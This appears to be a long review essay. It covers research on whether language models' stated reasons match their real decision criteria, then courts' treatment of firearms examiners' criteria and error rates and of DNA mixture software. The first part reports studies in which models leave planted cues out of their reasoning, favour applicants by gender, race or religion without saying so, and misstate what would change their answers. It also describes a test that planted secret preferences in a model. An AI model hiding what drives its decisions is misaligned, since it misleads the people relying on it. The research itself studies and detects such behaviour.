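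The 58% probably makes the lists look worse than they are, because it compares the best of 15 unlisted features with the worst of three listed ones, and one of the 15 may score higher by luck. The prompts contained only three or four risky elements, so there was usually at most one unlisted element to compare. More reasoning seemed to help, as the share of adviser cases in which GPT-5.4 omitted a more sufficient feature fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting.

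In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) studied a task closer to forensic comparison. Three models judged whether two database records described the same thing, such as one camera listed by two shops. The models' explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful. Explanations produced by repeatedly altering the records and observing the answers were more trustworthy, but each required many runs. Using the model's stated reasons to decide which features to alter first gave similar quality with as little as a tenth of the computation. Even an unreliable explanation can therefore help identify what to test.

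### Supplying the fact that a model called missing

A model can also explain a decision by naming something the rejected option lacks. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such explanations from six small open models by supplying the missing fact. The "candidates" are possible answers to quiz questions, such as films, not job applicants.

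One question asked which of two films had the director who died later. Llama-3.1-8B chose *Nootrukku Nooru*. Its stated reason for ruling out *The Hole in the Wall* was that the film's profile did not mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence giving the year of death as 2010 and asked again. The date was made up, but the model's only stated objection was that the information was missing. The model then chose *The Hole in the Wall*, so its stated reason had affected its choice, even though that film was not one of the two in the question.

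Any added sentence might change a model's decision, so Rastogi also tried an irrelevant sentence of about the same length in the same profile. The table counts the questions, out of 1,264, on which only one of the two sentences made the model switch to the option it had rejected.

| | Only the missing fact | Only the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Three models, four options | 25 | 7 |
| Three other models, four options | 10 | 6 |
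| The first three models, six options | 32 | 15 |

The missing fact did better in every row, but only the first difference remains statistically significant after correcting for the study's 12 comparisons.

The strongest result came when Rastogi also added the irrelevant sentence to an option that the model had never mentioned. With six options, the sentence made the model switch to the rejected option but not the unmentioned one on 36 questions, and the reverse happened on nine. The rejected option tends to be the model's second choice, so almost any change to it may be enough to make the model switch. A tester who added only the missing fact would have attributed some of these switches to the stated reason.

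The relevant and irrelevant sentences also differed in how naturally they read. In the third of questions where they read most similarly, the effect in the first row weakened enough that chance could explain it. Many of the added facts were dates, which could properly change the answer to a question about who died first. Rastogi concludes that nobody yet knows whether the stated reason caused the original decision.

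In any test of this kind, the tester can check whether a model's specific complaints are true before altering anything. In the study, about 32% of these complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained the fact the model said was missing. The scoring program also needs checking. An early version read the rejected option as the chosen one in 17% of the responses that Rastogi could verify, and would have produced six significant results instead of four.

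### Influences that models leave out

In the hidden-cue test, the tester starts by planting an influence. Turpin and colleagues (2023) added cues to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that the cues changed models' answers. The models did not mention the cues in their written reasoning.

Later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen, Benton and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. In Young's own test of 12 open-weight models, rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Rates also varied with the kind of cue. Models acknowledged a stolen answer key 79% of the time, but acknowledged a claim that they had given the same answer before only 36% of the time.

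These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, perhaps because the test's cues were more explicit or its definition of an acknowledgment looser. Two ways of scoring the same Qwen3.5-27B responses gave 68% and 99%. By a rough keyword count, models mentioned the cue in about 88% of their reasoning texts but only 29% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the answer would miss most of the acknowledgments.

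A planted cue tests whether a model leaves one particular influence out of its stated reasons, but an employer needs to know which features of real applications affect decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for those features in seven models that screened job, loan and university applications. A helper model read 30 sample applications and proposed features that might matter. For each feature, it then wrote two versions of many applications, one with the feature and one without. The researchers reported a feature if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the screening model cited it in at most 30% of the pairs that received different decisions.

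When the models read résumés and decided whom to interview, five of the seven favored women without citing gender, and five favored applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black. These effects were about 3 to 5 percentage points. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair of applications that differed only by a sentence about religion, the model approved one and rejected the other. It treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive in the rejection but as outweighed by other strengths in the approval.

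A handful of cases is too few to reliably show effects this small. If a name changes the decision for 4% of applicants, a tester who changes the name on ten résumés has a two-in-three chance of seeing no difference. The researchers used between 766 and 2,500 applications per feature.

The researchers also tested their method by instructing a model to secretly favor certain features. The method found 34 of the 40 secret preferences. It can still miss a preference that a model mentions but denies using. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and the method counted such remarks as disclosure.

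### Asking a model what would reverse its answer

An examiner who says she needs ten matching minutiae has stated a threshold that researchers can test. The closest equivalent for a model is a statement of what would have to change for it to answer differently. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for such statements and then tested them.

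The cases were simple enough for the researchers to map where each model's answer actually changed. For heart disease, they listed only age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and got the model's answer to all 1,936 combinations of the values they allowed. They did the same for incomes and house prices. After each answer, they asked the model to change the case so that its answer would flip, then looked up its actual answer to the changed case.

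A statement can be true and still say little about the threshold. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient with a blood pressure of 150 and would stop doing so at 138. If it names 110, the answer does change, but the doctor learns only that the threshold is somewhere between 110 and 150. If it names 145, the statement is false. The researchers measured how far a successful change overshot:

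excess distance = distance to the model's changed case − distance to the nearest case that reverses its answer

On this scale, 1 is the distance from one extreme of the dataset to the other.

When the researchers asked for any change that would reverse the answer, models nearly always succeeded, but they changed more than they needed to. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, with an average excess distance of 0.50 on heart disease. When asked to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest possible house, with the most bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, 46% of the time. An examiner would overshoot in the same way if she said that she would make an identification with 40 minutiae when far fewer would be enough for her.

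When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little. On the income questions, the average success rate fell from 97% to 36%. Across all three datasets, models found the smallest sufficient change only 15% of the time.

Random variation doesn't explain these failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed changes failed with every wording. Poor arithmetic doesn't explain them either, at least for o3, which always picked the nearest of four cases when asked. DeepSeek-R1 70B may have failed because it didn't try to predict its own answer. In 30 examples of its reasoning that the researchers read, it never did, and it often wrote as if the question were about some other model. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

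These models are now old, and the problem may have eased. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed edits that changed their decisions. One way of prompting made the edits smaller and more like the reasons people give, but less likely to change the decision. A doctor who wants to use a stated threshold should therefore have someone run the changed case through the model to see whether its decision changes.

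### A model that admitted to stereotyping

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" The models had to match each answer to its writer, who was 17, 28 or 45. The 17-year-old had written formally and cautiously, while the 45-year-old had written about hockey tickets.

DeepSeek V4 got 23% of the matches right, compared with the third expected from guessing, yet its average stated confidence was 88%. It attributed the teenager's answer to an adult in 38 of 42 sessions. After each session, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked for an explanation. DeepSeek V4 used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. Lee concludes that the model that described its bias most fluently was also "most governed by it".

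GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate, at 25%, but used the word in only two of 114 explanations. The data therefore support a more modest claim, that how readily a model admits to stereotyping is a poor guide to how much it stereotypes. The model also wrote its explanations after learning the right answers, and a word count can't distinguish a real diagnosis from a stock apology. The error rates come from only three texts and may not hold for other writing.

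Rewriting the texts would have directly tested whether formal language caused the errors, but Lee did not do this. If DeepSeek V4 attributed a casual version of the teenager's answer to the teenager, formality would be a likely cause. Lee did warn the models that writers may adapt their style to their audience. The warning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 63% to 84% but had no detectable effect on DeepSeek V4, even though DeepSeek V4 could describe the problem afterwards.

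### Models trained to follow known criteria

Researchers usually have to infer a model's real criterion from its answers. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, avoided this by training the criterion in. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five respects, such as size and ceiling height. Each respect had a random weight *w* between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option with the higher score:

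score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>5</sub>*x*<sub>5</sub>,

where each *x* is the option's value on that feature, adjusted to a common scale.

The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights behind those choices. Both models learned to choose according to the weights. In a separate session, the researchers asked the models how heavily they weighed each feature, and the answers correlated with the weights the models actually used (*r* = 0.54 and 0.50). Answers from versions without this training had almost no correlation with those weights (*r* = 0.10 and −0.01), so common sense does not explain the result.

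The researchers then gave the models practice at accurate reporting by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters. On the other half, the correlations rose further, to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for choices on which the models had received no preference training, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. The best result that Plunkett's group cites for people is about 0.80. These results are good evidence that a model can learn to state its criteria with useful accuracy, at least for choices that depend on a few weights.

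*Can LLMs Introspect?* objects that the training may also have taught the models facts about their own preferences. A model could then recall these facts without observing how it decides, much as an examiner can recite her laboratory's rule. A recalled description may be accurate at first but become outdated if later training changes the decisions and not the description.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on open models and examined their internals. Partway through training, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters made choices that fitted the intended weights well (*r* = 0.82), but its reports hardly matched its choices (0.25). With more training, the fit of its choices improved only a little, to 0.92, while the match between its reports and choices rose to 0.83. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well,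 but with ordinary training they never learned to report accurately. Good decisions therefore don't show that a model can describe its criterion.

The researchers then compared 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair chose equally well, but only one gave accurate reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of the trained component contributed to the choices and to the reports. These two patterns of contribution were more alike in the accurate models, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the others. This suggests that accurate reports can draw on the same information as the decisions. But the two groups' similarity scores overlapped, so researchers can't yet use the method to certify an individual model.

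### What a failed test shows

If a model's answer stays the same when the tester changes the stated reason, the reason may be false, or it may be redundant, as with the patient who had both chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing. The tester could separate these possibilities by hiding the other findings and keeping the chest pain. If the answer is still yes, the chest pain was enough by itself, though the test doesn't show that the model relied on it when it had both findings.

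The change may also have been too small to affect the decision. Pawar and colleagues found that answers changed less often when they moved a feature to a neighboring value than when they moved it to the opposite extreme. If the tester lowers a patient's cholesterol from 280 to 270 and the answer is still yes, cholesterol may still be the reason.

Large changes can create unnatural cases, and the model may react to the oddity. One of Arcuschin's loan applications combined the name Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation. An edit can also change more than the tester intended, since a woman's name on a résumé may suggest something about her occupation as well as her sex. Arcuschin and colleagues used another model to look for such side effects and discarded 42% of the proposed features as a result. A tester can also make an irrelevant change of similar size in the same place, as Rastogi did,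 and count only the relevant change's additional effect.

A model that doesn't mention an influence may have given an incomplete explanation rather than a false one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, had three small models repeatedly answer questions containing hidden cues. When the cue was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B had an almost 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference for cues hidden in the question's formatting or in data tags. The researchers argue that much of the apparent dishonesty about the professor's opinion is selective reporting. Even if they are right, a doctor or hiring manager normally reads only one explanation, which may omit the influence.

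## How courts have treated examiners' criteria and error rates

A jury usually hears one firearms examiner explain one identification, and it cannot repeat the comparison to check the explanation. In the United States, a judge can therefore decide beforehand whether the jury may hear the examiner's opinion and how the examiner may word it. Judges increasingly consult studies of examiners when making this decision, but they have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data.

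### The rules for admitting expert evidence

For much of the twentieth century, many American courts followed Frye v. United States, a 1923 decision that required an expert's method to be generally accepted in its own field. Firearms examiners accept their own method, so it passed easily. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court instead told federal trial judges to check that a method is reliable, and suggested five questions:

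- Can people test the method, and have they done so?
- Have other experts reviewed it, and has anyone published it?
- What is its known or potential error rate?
- Do any standards control how people apply it?
- Does the relevant community generally accept it?

No single factor decides whether a judge admits expert testimony. In 1997, the U.S. Supreme Court said a judge may exclude an opinion if there is too great an "analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. In 1999, it ruled that judges must also check the reliability of testimony based on skill or experience, so examiners cannot avoid scrutiny by calling their work a craft.

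Federal Rule of Evidence 702 contains similar requirements. An amendment effective 1 December 2023 spells out that the side offering the expert must show that the opinion meets them. It also stresses that the opinion must rest on a reliable application of the method to the facts, not just on a reliable method. The drafting committee called the amendment "especially pertinent" to forensic evidence, according to *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), a survey of more than 300 rulings.

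State courts set their own tests. Maryland's judges consider ten factors, including the five from Daubert. Iowa's judges mainly ask whether the testimony would help the jury and whether the witness is qualified.

Daubert itself did little to make judges more skeptical of firearms examiners. More than half of the rulings in the survey date from 2009 or later. In 2009, the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, reported that there were too few studies to establish how reliable and repeatable the methods were.

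### The PCAST report and the reply to it

In 2016, PCAST proposed a scientific test for what judges were supposed to check. Fader (2023) summarizes the test's two requirements in *Kobina Ebo Abruquah v. State of Maryland*. A method has "foundational validity" if studies have shown that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at levels that have been measured and suit its intended use. It has "validity as applied" if the examiner has used it reliably in practice.

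Nobody can inspect an examiner's judgment of "sufficient agreement" step by step. PCAST concluded that only black-box studies can validate such a subjective method, and that experience, certification, and confidence cannot replace them. It called AFTE's criterion circular and found only one properly designed firearms study, an early one by Ames Laboratory that covered cartridge cases but not bullets. PCAST considered one study too few to establish the foundational validity of firearms analysis.

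The profession and prosecutors replied partly by citing studies of a kind that PCAST had criticized. In one, published by the firearms examiner James Hamby and colleagues in 2019, 697 examiners tried to match 10,455 bullets to ten consecutively made barrels. They reached no definite conclusion on eight bullets and got none wrong. But the examiners knew that every bullet had a match in the set. A study from Miami-Dade County included some bullets with no match, and PCAST put its false positive rate at about 100 times that of studies in which every bullet had one.

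The FBI and Ames Laboratory gave a better reply by running the kind of test PCAST had asked for. By 2023, prosecutors in a Washington case were calling the PCAST report outdated because of such newer research, in their brief *US v Stevenson Opp to Daubert motion*. Hamby, testifying for the prosecution in Maryland, agreed that a subjective method needs empirical testing by several groups. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the existing tests are good enough than about whether examiners need testing.

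### Williams and Tibbs

In September 2010, someone shot Min Soo Kang in Washington, D.C. Police found a pistol in Marlon Williams's bedroom, and an examiner told the jury that it had fired three bullets recovered from Kang's car. He said he had no doubt, because the markings were "unique to that gun and that gun only".

In *Marlon Williams v. United States* (Easterly, 2019), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals held that an examiner may not say without qualification that a specific gun fired a specific bullet. The defense had not objected to such testimony, and the court had let it stand before reconsidering the case. Writing for the court, Easterly relied on scientific reports, including the National Research Council's finding that nobody knew how many points of similarity would justify a given level of confidence. The court still upheld the conviction because the other evidence was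 strong, especially Williams's fingerprints on the car.

The court left open what a properly qualified opinion would be. In a separate opinion, Easterly suggested that an examiner might be allowed to link a bullet to a gun if he could also give a verifiable error rate. In an earlier opinion in the same case, which Open Casebook's *Beyond Exclusion* quotes, she wrote that a claim of certainty about toolmarks "has the same probative value as the vision of a psychic".

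That September, Judge Todd Edelman of the District's trial court went further in United States v. Tibbs. An examiner had concluded that a pistol fired a cartridge case found at a homicide. Edelman heard several experts, reviewed the studies and found too little evidence that examiners can make such identifications reliably. According to Temple Law School's *"Bullet" Points* (2020), he also rejected the idea that journals written by and for firearms examiners provide real peer review. He allowed the examiner to say, at most, that the pistol "cannot be excluded" as the source.

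A later case before Edelman showed why his caution was reasonable. The city's crime laboratory had reported that one gun fired the cartridge cases found at two killings. Prosecutors took the unusual step of asking for a check by independent examiners, who concluded that there were two guns. The laboratory's own examiners re-examined the evidence and agreed, but after meeting with managers they reported "inconclusive". An audit found that the managers had acted to conceal the errors, and the laboratory lost its accreditation. According to *Judging Firearms Evidence*, the discovery began with a spot-check, not with anything in the original examiners' explanation.

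In December 2019, a federal judge in New York imposed a similar limit in United States v. Shipp and called the "sufficient agreement" standard "circular and subjective". The judge still found that the method had received adequate peer review, largely because PCAST had criticized it thoroughly.

### Adams and the problem of replication

In March 2020, the court in *United States of America v. Odell Tony Adams* (Mosman, 2020) excluded most of the disputed toolmark evidence against a man charged with illegally possessing two guns. It allowed the examiner to describe what he had observed but not to testify to a match.

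Judge Mosman considered whether anyone could disprove or replicate the method, and found that the expert had offered no evidence that his analysis could be replicated. Another judge in the District of Oregon recounts this finding in *U.S. v. Rhodes* (2023), but notes that other courts have repeatedly found toolmark identification testable, and that even Judge Edelman did so in *Tibbs*.

The disagreement partly depends on what "testable" means. A black-box study can test whether examiners' conclusions are right, but testing a criterion requires that someone else can apply it and see whether they reach the same conclusion. An examiner who says only that the agreement was sufficient has not given a second person enough to apply. Mosman's approach requires more of the explanation than PCAST did, because PCAST would accept an unexplained judgment from examiners with a good enough record.

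### Abruquah v. State

The Maryland decision discusses the criterion and the studies most fully. In August 2012, police found Ivan Aguirre-Herrera shot dead in the house he shared with Kobina Abruquah, who owned a Taurus revolver. The firearms examiner, Scott McVeigh, testified that the revolver had fired four bullets and a fragment. The trial judge had barred him from claiming any level of certainty, but let him report an identification.

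In June 2023, the Supreme Court of Maryland ruled 4–3 that McVeigh should have been allowed to testify only that the marks on the bullets were consistent with marks from the Taurus, not that the Taurus had fired them. The court vacated the convictions and ordered a new trial.

Chief Justice Fader found that "sufficient agreement" gave examiners no guide beyond their own judgment. Under cross-examination, McVeigh could not name the smallest number of matching individual characteristics he had ever relied on, or even say whether it had been as low as two. The FBI and Ames researchers had written that an examiner's threshold is "unconsciously assigned for each examination". They were defending inconclusive answers, but the court took the statement as evidence that the standard did little to constrain examiners.

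The court called the low false positive rate "by far the most persuasive piece of evidence" in the examiners' favor, but doubted that it applied to casework. It had three main reasons:

- **Inconclusive answers.** Examiners knew they were being tested and that an inconclusive answer would not count against them. If the court counted only the inconclusives that leaned toward identification as errors, the false positive rate for bullets would rise from 0.7% to about 10%.
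- **The type of gun.** Examiners correctly identified 89.7% of mated bullet sets from Berettas but only 56.6% of those from Rugers. The record contained almost nothing about where a Taurus would fall.
- **Verification.** Hamby testified that in decades of casework he had never known a second examiner to disagree with the first. In the test, different examiners disagreed often. The second examiner in casework knew the first one's answer, so the court took this perfect record as a sign that the studies did not reflect casework.

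McVeigh had also testified that repeatability was "not in question". By the next hearing, the FBI and Ames results had shown that examiners changed their answers on about a third of nonmated bullet sets when they judged them a second time. McVeigh was probably sincere, but examiners seldom find out whether they would judge the same bullets the same way again.

The dissenting judges thought the majority should have deferred to the trial judge. One of them, Justice Gould, argued that only definite conclusions matter for accuracy, much as Arkes and Koehler do. But this doesn't resolve the majority's concern about the Taurus, since an error rate measured on other guns may not apply to it.

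### What limited wording tells a jury

Judges who limit testimony have chosen very different wording, and the Maryland opinion collects many examples. The table runs from the strongest claim to the weakest.

| What the examiner could say | Case |
|---|---|
| A match, to "100%" certainty | Natson, 2007 |
| A match, to a "reasonable degree of ballistic certainty" | Monteiro, 2006 |
| A match, with no statement of certainty | Willock, 2010 |
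| "More likely than not" the same gun | Glynn, 2008 |
| The marks are consistent | Medley, 2018; Abruquah, 2023 |
| The gun cannot be excluded | Tibbs, 2019; Shipp, 2019 |
| Observations only, with no match | Adams, 2020 |

One judge, Paul Grimm, allowed examiners to claim less as the research changed. In Willock, he recommended allowing testimony of a match without any statement of certainty. Eight years later, in Medley, he limited the examiner, McVeigh, to the word "consistent".

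Maryland courts have since accepted weaker wording too. In August 2025, an appeals court upheld testimony that a single unknown gun could not be excluded as the source of evidence from two crime scenes, according to Mealey's *Maryland Firearms Examiner's Testimony Is Admissible Under Abruquah, Court Says* (2025).

Weaker phrases such as "consistent with" and "cannot exclude" avoid overclaiming, but they are vague. An examiner could call marks "consistent" with the suspect's gun whether half of all guns would leave them or only one in 10,000 would, and a juror who hears the word cannot tell which. *Judging Firearms Evidence* questions whether careful phrasing tells jurors enough about the method's limits, though it cites an experiment with mock jurors in which "cannot exclude" did influence verdicts.

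An examiner could give the jury test results instead. In the FBI and Ames test, examiners made an identification on 76.6% of bullet sets from the same gun and 0.7% of sets from different guns, so an identification was about 109 times as common when the bullets came from the same gun. The jury would also need to hear that the examiners were volunteers, that the test used particular guns, and that the rates may not apply to the examiner or gun in the case. Even so, jurors would learn more from these figures than from the word "consistent", and the figures are close to the qualification that Easterly had in mind.

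A developer has the same choice with a heart disease model, which could report "findings consistent with heart disease" instead of "this patient has heart disease". The weaker wording is easier to defend, but a doctor would learn more from how often the model uses it for patients who have heart disease and for those who don't.

### Admitting the opinion and relying on cross-examination

Most courts still admit firearms identifications, and some set no limits on how examiners word them. The Iowa Supreme Court reviews several of these decisions in its May 2026 ruling in *Donald Lee Wyldes Jr. v. State of Iowa* (available on FindLaw).

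In United States v. Romero-Lobato (2019), a federal judge in Nevada found that four of the five Daubert factors favored the evidence and only the lack of controlling standards counted against it. The judge knew of no federal decision that had banned such testimony outright and would not be the first to do so without "a remarkable argument supported by remarkable evidence".

A federal judge in Florida reached the same result in United States v. Pete (July 2023), a month after the Maryland decision. The judge also saw the lack of objective standards as the only weakness and thought that low error rates and other factors outweighed it. The judge reasoned that inexperienced examiners might make most of the errors, so a highly experienced one deserves more trust. PCAST had rejected experience as a substitute for test results. The FBI and Ames data show that a few examiners make most of the errors,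 but a court would need the witness's own test results to know whether he is one of them.

The 2023 amendment to Rule 702 has not stopped such rulings. In United States v. Lang, in July 2025, another federal judge in Florida refused to make an examiner qualify his findings, because the defense could cross-examine him and call its own expert. A month later, in a different case called United States v. Williams, a federal judge in Illinois said that research kept supporting the field and showed a consistently low error rate.

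In a 2020 federal case in Washington, the judge took a middle course, according to Midpage's *United States v. Harris*. He admitted an examiner's testimony within the Justice Department's own limits on wording, and also relied on cross-examination and a jury instruction. In *United States of America v. Delonta Stevenson*, Demeo (2023) denied a motion to exclude or limit the same examiner's testimony. She sat on the same trial court as Edelman, so the judge assigned to a case can matter as much as the research.

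Cross-examination can expose a weak explanation, as it did when McVeigh could not give a minimum number of matching features. But it depends on a lawyer who knows what to ask, and often on a second expert. Anthony Hinton spent about 30 years on death row in Alabama after a state examiner concluded that six bullets came from the revolver in his house. In 2014, the US Supreme Court ruled in his favor because his lawyer had failed to get a competent firearms expert, and he was later freed. Cross-examination also works poorly against an examiner who is sincerely certain. The judge in Glynn said so when he limited the examiner's testimony to "more likely than not".

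### The Iowa ruling

Donnie Wyldes has been serving a life sentence since 1987 for the murder of Ronald Starnes, a retired farmer. Police never found the gun. An examiner, Robert Harvey, testified that a single rifle had fired ten cartridge cases, seven from the farmhouse and three from a nearby road, and the defense's expert agreed. Harvey said each case had a deep gouge, which he called "very unique".

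Harvey also tried to show how rare the gouge was. Investigators had collected 18,000 cases from a shooting range, and 91, or about 0.5%, had a similar mark. This figure may overstate how informative the gouge is, because one rifle can leave many cases. If 50 rifles had been used at the range and one made all 91 marks, 2% of the rifles had the defect. Investigators had chosen the range because Wyldes practiced there, so some of the 91 cases could have come from his own rifle.

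Wyldes argued that modern research had discredited Harvey's testimony. Law professors, scientists and statisticians supported him in *Brief of Amici Curiae Criminal Law Scholars, Scientists and Statisticians* (Sease, Brumme and colleagues, 2024), asking the court to find firearms identification inadmissible. The brief overstates how often examiners in the FBI and Ames test failed to repeat their own conclusions. It gives a range of 21% to 70%, but the true range was 21% to 38%. The 70% figure comes from comparisons between different examiners.

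The Iowa court rejected Wyldes's appeal. It found that the studies show low error rates and that their repeatability and reproducibility results also suggest the method is reliable. David Faigman, a law dean who testified in the Maryland case, had called those repeatability and reproducibility results "shockingly low". The Iowa justices did not explain why agreement at these levels is good enough.

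They also misdescribed the error rates for cartridge cases, writing that the state's figures of 0.92% and 1.76% exclude inconclusive answers. Those figures count inconclusive answers as comparisons without error. Excluding them gives 1.9% and 2.3%. The difference is small here, but the mistake shows how easily a court can misunderstand what an error rate measures.

The ruling supports unlimited testimony less than it might seem to. Iowa has a low bar for admitting experts, and Wyldes had to show that the new research would probably have changed the verdict. The court accepted that his best argument was against Harvey's claim of certainty, but thought a jury would have convicted him without that claim. He had lied about owning a rifle, his friends contradicted his alibi, and he matched the survivor's description of the killer.

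### Did judges want an explanation or an error rate?

Most of these judges gave more weight to error rates than to the examiner's ability to state a criterion. In Romero-Lobato and Pete, the judges accepted that the method lacked objective standards but admitted it because the measured error rates were low. In Williams, Easterly thought a verifiable error rate might be enough to support an identification. The main exception is Adams, where Mosman excluded the match when the expert could not show that anyone else could replicate his analysis.

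In Abruquah, the examiners' criteria and error rates were connected. If examiners could say how much agreement they need, a court could check whether the same threshold would work for a Taurus. Without a stated threshold, the court had to rely on an error rate measured on other guns. A stated criterion can help a court apply test results to a new case, but only if examiners follow it, and a black-box test like the FBI and Ames one cannot show whether they do.

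The Maryland judges did not accept a sincere and careful explanation in place of this evidence. They accepted that McVeigh was a "consummate professional", and Grimm had praised his honesty just as warmly, yet both courts limited what he could say. Other courts have relied more on the witness's qualifications. In one case in CSAFE's database of rulings, an appeals court upheld an examiner's testimony because of her training, experience and proficiency tests. Such tests may be a poor measure of skill, because examiners rarely if ever fail them, according to evidence in the Maryland case.

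Some firearms examiners use a more explicit criterion than AFTE's standard. They count consecutive matching striae, the fine parallel scratches on a bullet, and require a minimum number in a row. Supporters say this is more objective, and a judge could follow it more easily. But fingerprint examiners under a point standard kept finding minutiae until they had enough, and firearms examiners could do the same with striae. If a court rewarded the count without testing it, examiners might give explanations that look better but reach the same conclusions.

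### Proposals from 2023 and 2025

In *Scientific guidelines for evaluating the validity of forensic feature-comparison methods*, Scurich, Faigman and Albright (2023) proposed four considerations to help judges weigh forensic comparison evidence more scientifically: whether the theory behind a method is plausible, whether the studies are well designed, whether other researchers can replicate the results, and whether there is a valid way to reason from group results to an individual case. They modeled these on guidelines epidemiologists use to judge causation, and did not intend them as a checklist with a passing score.

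The last consideration goes beyond the usual Daubert questions. A false positive rate of 0.7% describes a group of examiners and a set of guns, but the jury has to judge one examiner's work on one gun. The judge in Pete dealt with this by trusting the witness's experience, and the Maryland court dealt with it by weakening the wording. Neither had data on how the individual examiner performed.

The Bullet Black Box Working Group, most of whose members are firearms examiners, made 14 unanimous recommendations in 2025. It said that examiners should not suggest in testimony that they always agree with one another. If the subject comes up, they should explain that most disagreements are about whether the evidence is sufficient, and that examiners rarely reach opposite conclusions about the same bullets. Anyone who cites the study's error rates should state which guns and ammunition were used and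 the condition of the bullets.

The group also wants a second examiner to verify every conclusion, including inconclusive ones, and at least some of these checks to be blind. Examiners should not choose their own verifiers, and verifiers should record their conclusions before discussing the case. In the study, only 12% of participants said their agency always required blind verification. Laboratories should also consider recording how often the two examiners disagree, so that courts can compare disagreement in casework with the results of volunteer studies.

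For the criterion itself, the group recommends documenting the decision well enough for an independent examiner to understand it, with photographs whenever it depends on individual characteristics. This would partly answer Mosman's objection in Adams, but it would not show whether the examiner based the conclusion on the photographed marks or picked them out afterwards.

The group was more cautious about sufficiency. It suspected that some participants did not understand what counts as sufficient agreement when a bullet has few striae, and it recommended training on such bullets. It said agencies "may wish" to consider more specific criteria but proposed none. A laboratory could follow all 14 recommendations and learn how often its examiners disagree about sufficiency, while each examiner continued to use a personal threshold.

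## Whether machine evidence needs an explanation or a performance record

Judges who admitted firearms identifications mostly relied on measured error rates, even when the examiner could not state a usable criterion. Judges face the same choice between an explanation and a performance record when the conclusion comes from a computer program. Some researchers want courts to require programs whose workings people can understand, while others think a good record in realistic tests is enough.

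### DNA mixture software

Suppose several people have touched a door handle at a crime scene, so a swab from it contains a mixture of their DNA. An analyst gives a program the DNA profile from the handle and the defendant's profile. The program then estimates a likelihood ratio, as Neumann and colleagues did for fingerprint marks:

*P*(handle profile if the defendant contributed) / *P*(handle profile if a random, unrelated person contributed instead)

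*Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) uses probabilistic genotyping programs as its main example. The creator of one of them, STRmix, reported in 2020 that the program had been used in more than 220,000 cases worldwide.

More than 20 factors affect how well programs that interpret DNA mixtures work, including the number of contributors, the amount of DNA and whether any contributors are related. In a 2016 case, two leading programs reached different conclusions about the same sample, much as two examiners can disagree about the same bullet.

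People call such a program a "black box" either because its calculations are too complex to follow or because its owner keeps them secret. A judge can end the secrecy by ordering the owner to disclose the program, but that doesn't make the calculations simpler.

### The case for a program people can read

Garrett and Rudin (2023), in *Interpretable algorithmic forensics*, argue that courts have wrongly accepted a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They cite computer science research in which "glass box" AI, built so that people can interpret it, can be more accurate than black-box AI, although both supporters and critics of black boxes tend to assume the opposite. They add that black boxes do predictably worse in settings like criminal justice. If they are right, a defendant loses the chance to check the program without any gain in accuracy. They therefore want the government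 to carry a heavy burden when it uses black-box AI in a criminal case, and they call for a right to interpretable forensic AI.

The door handle example shows why a readable program is useful. Suppose the program assumes three contributors, but a defense expert sees signs of a fourth. If she can read the program's rule, she can find where it makes that assumption and recalculate the ratio with four people. She can also look for kinds of sample that the rule would handle badly, even if nobody has tested them. If she has only the ratio, she can only tell the jury that the program might be wrong. The Maryland court in *Abruquah* had no such rule to examine when it had to decide whether error rates from other guns applied to a Taurus.

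But Abebe and colleagues point out that reviewing a program's source code may reveal little about its error rate, even though it can confirm that the program carries out its statistical model correctly. The two programs in the 2016 case could have disagreed because they started from different assumptions, even if neither contained coding mistakes.

Glass-box AI can be more accurate, but it may not be for every task, so the accuracy claim also needs testing on each one. DNA software works from a limited set of laboratory measurements, while a face comparison system starts from thousands of pixels. A short, readable rule may be much harder to find for pixels. A laboratory choosing between two face comparison systems would have to run both on the same faces.

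### The case for a program that has passed its tests

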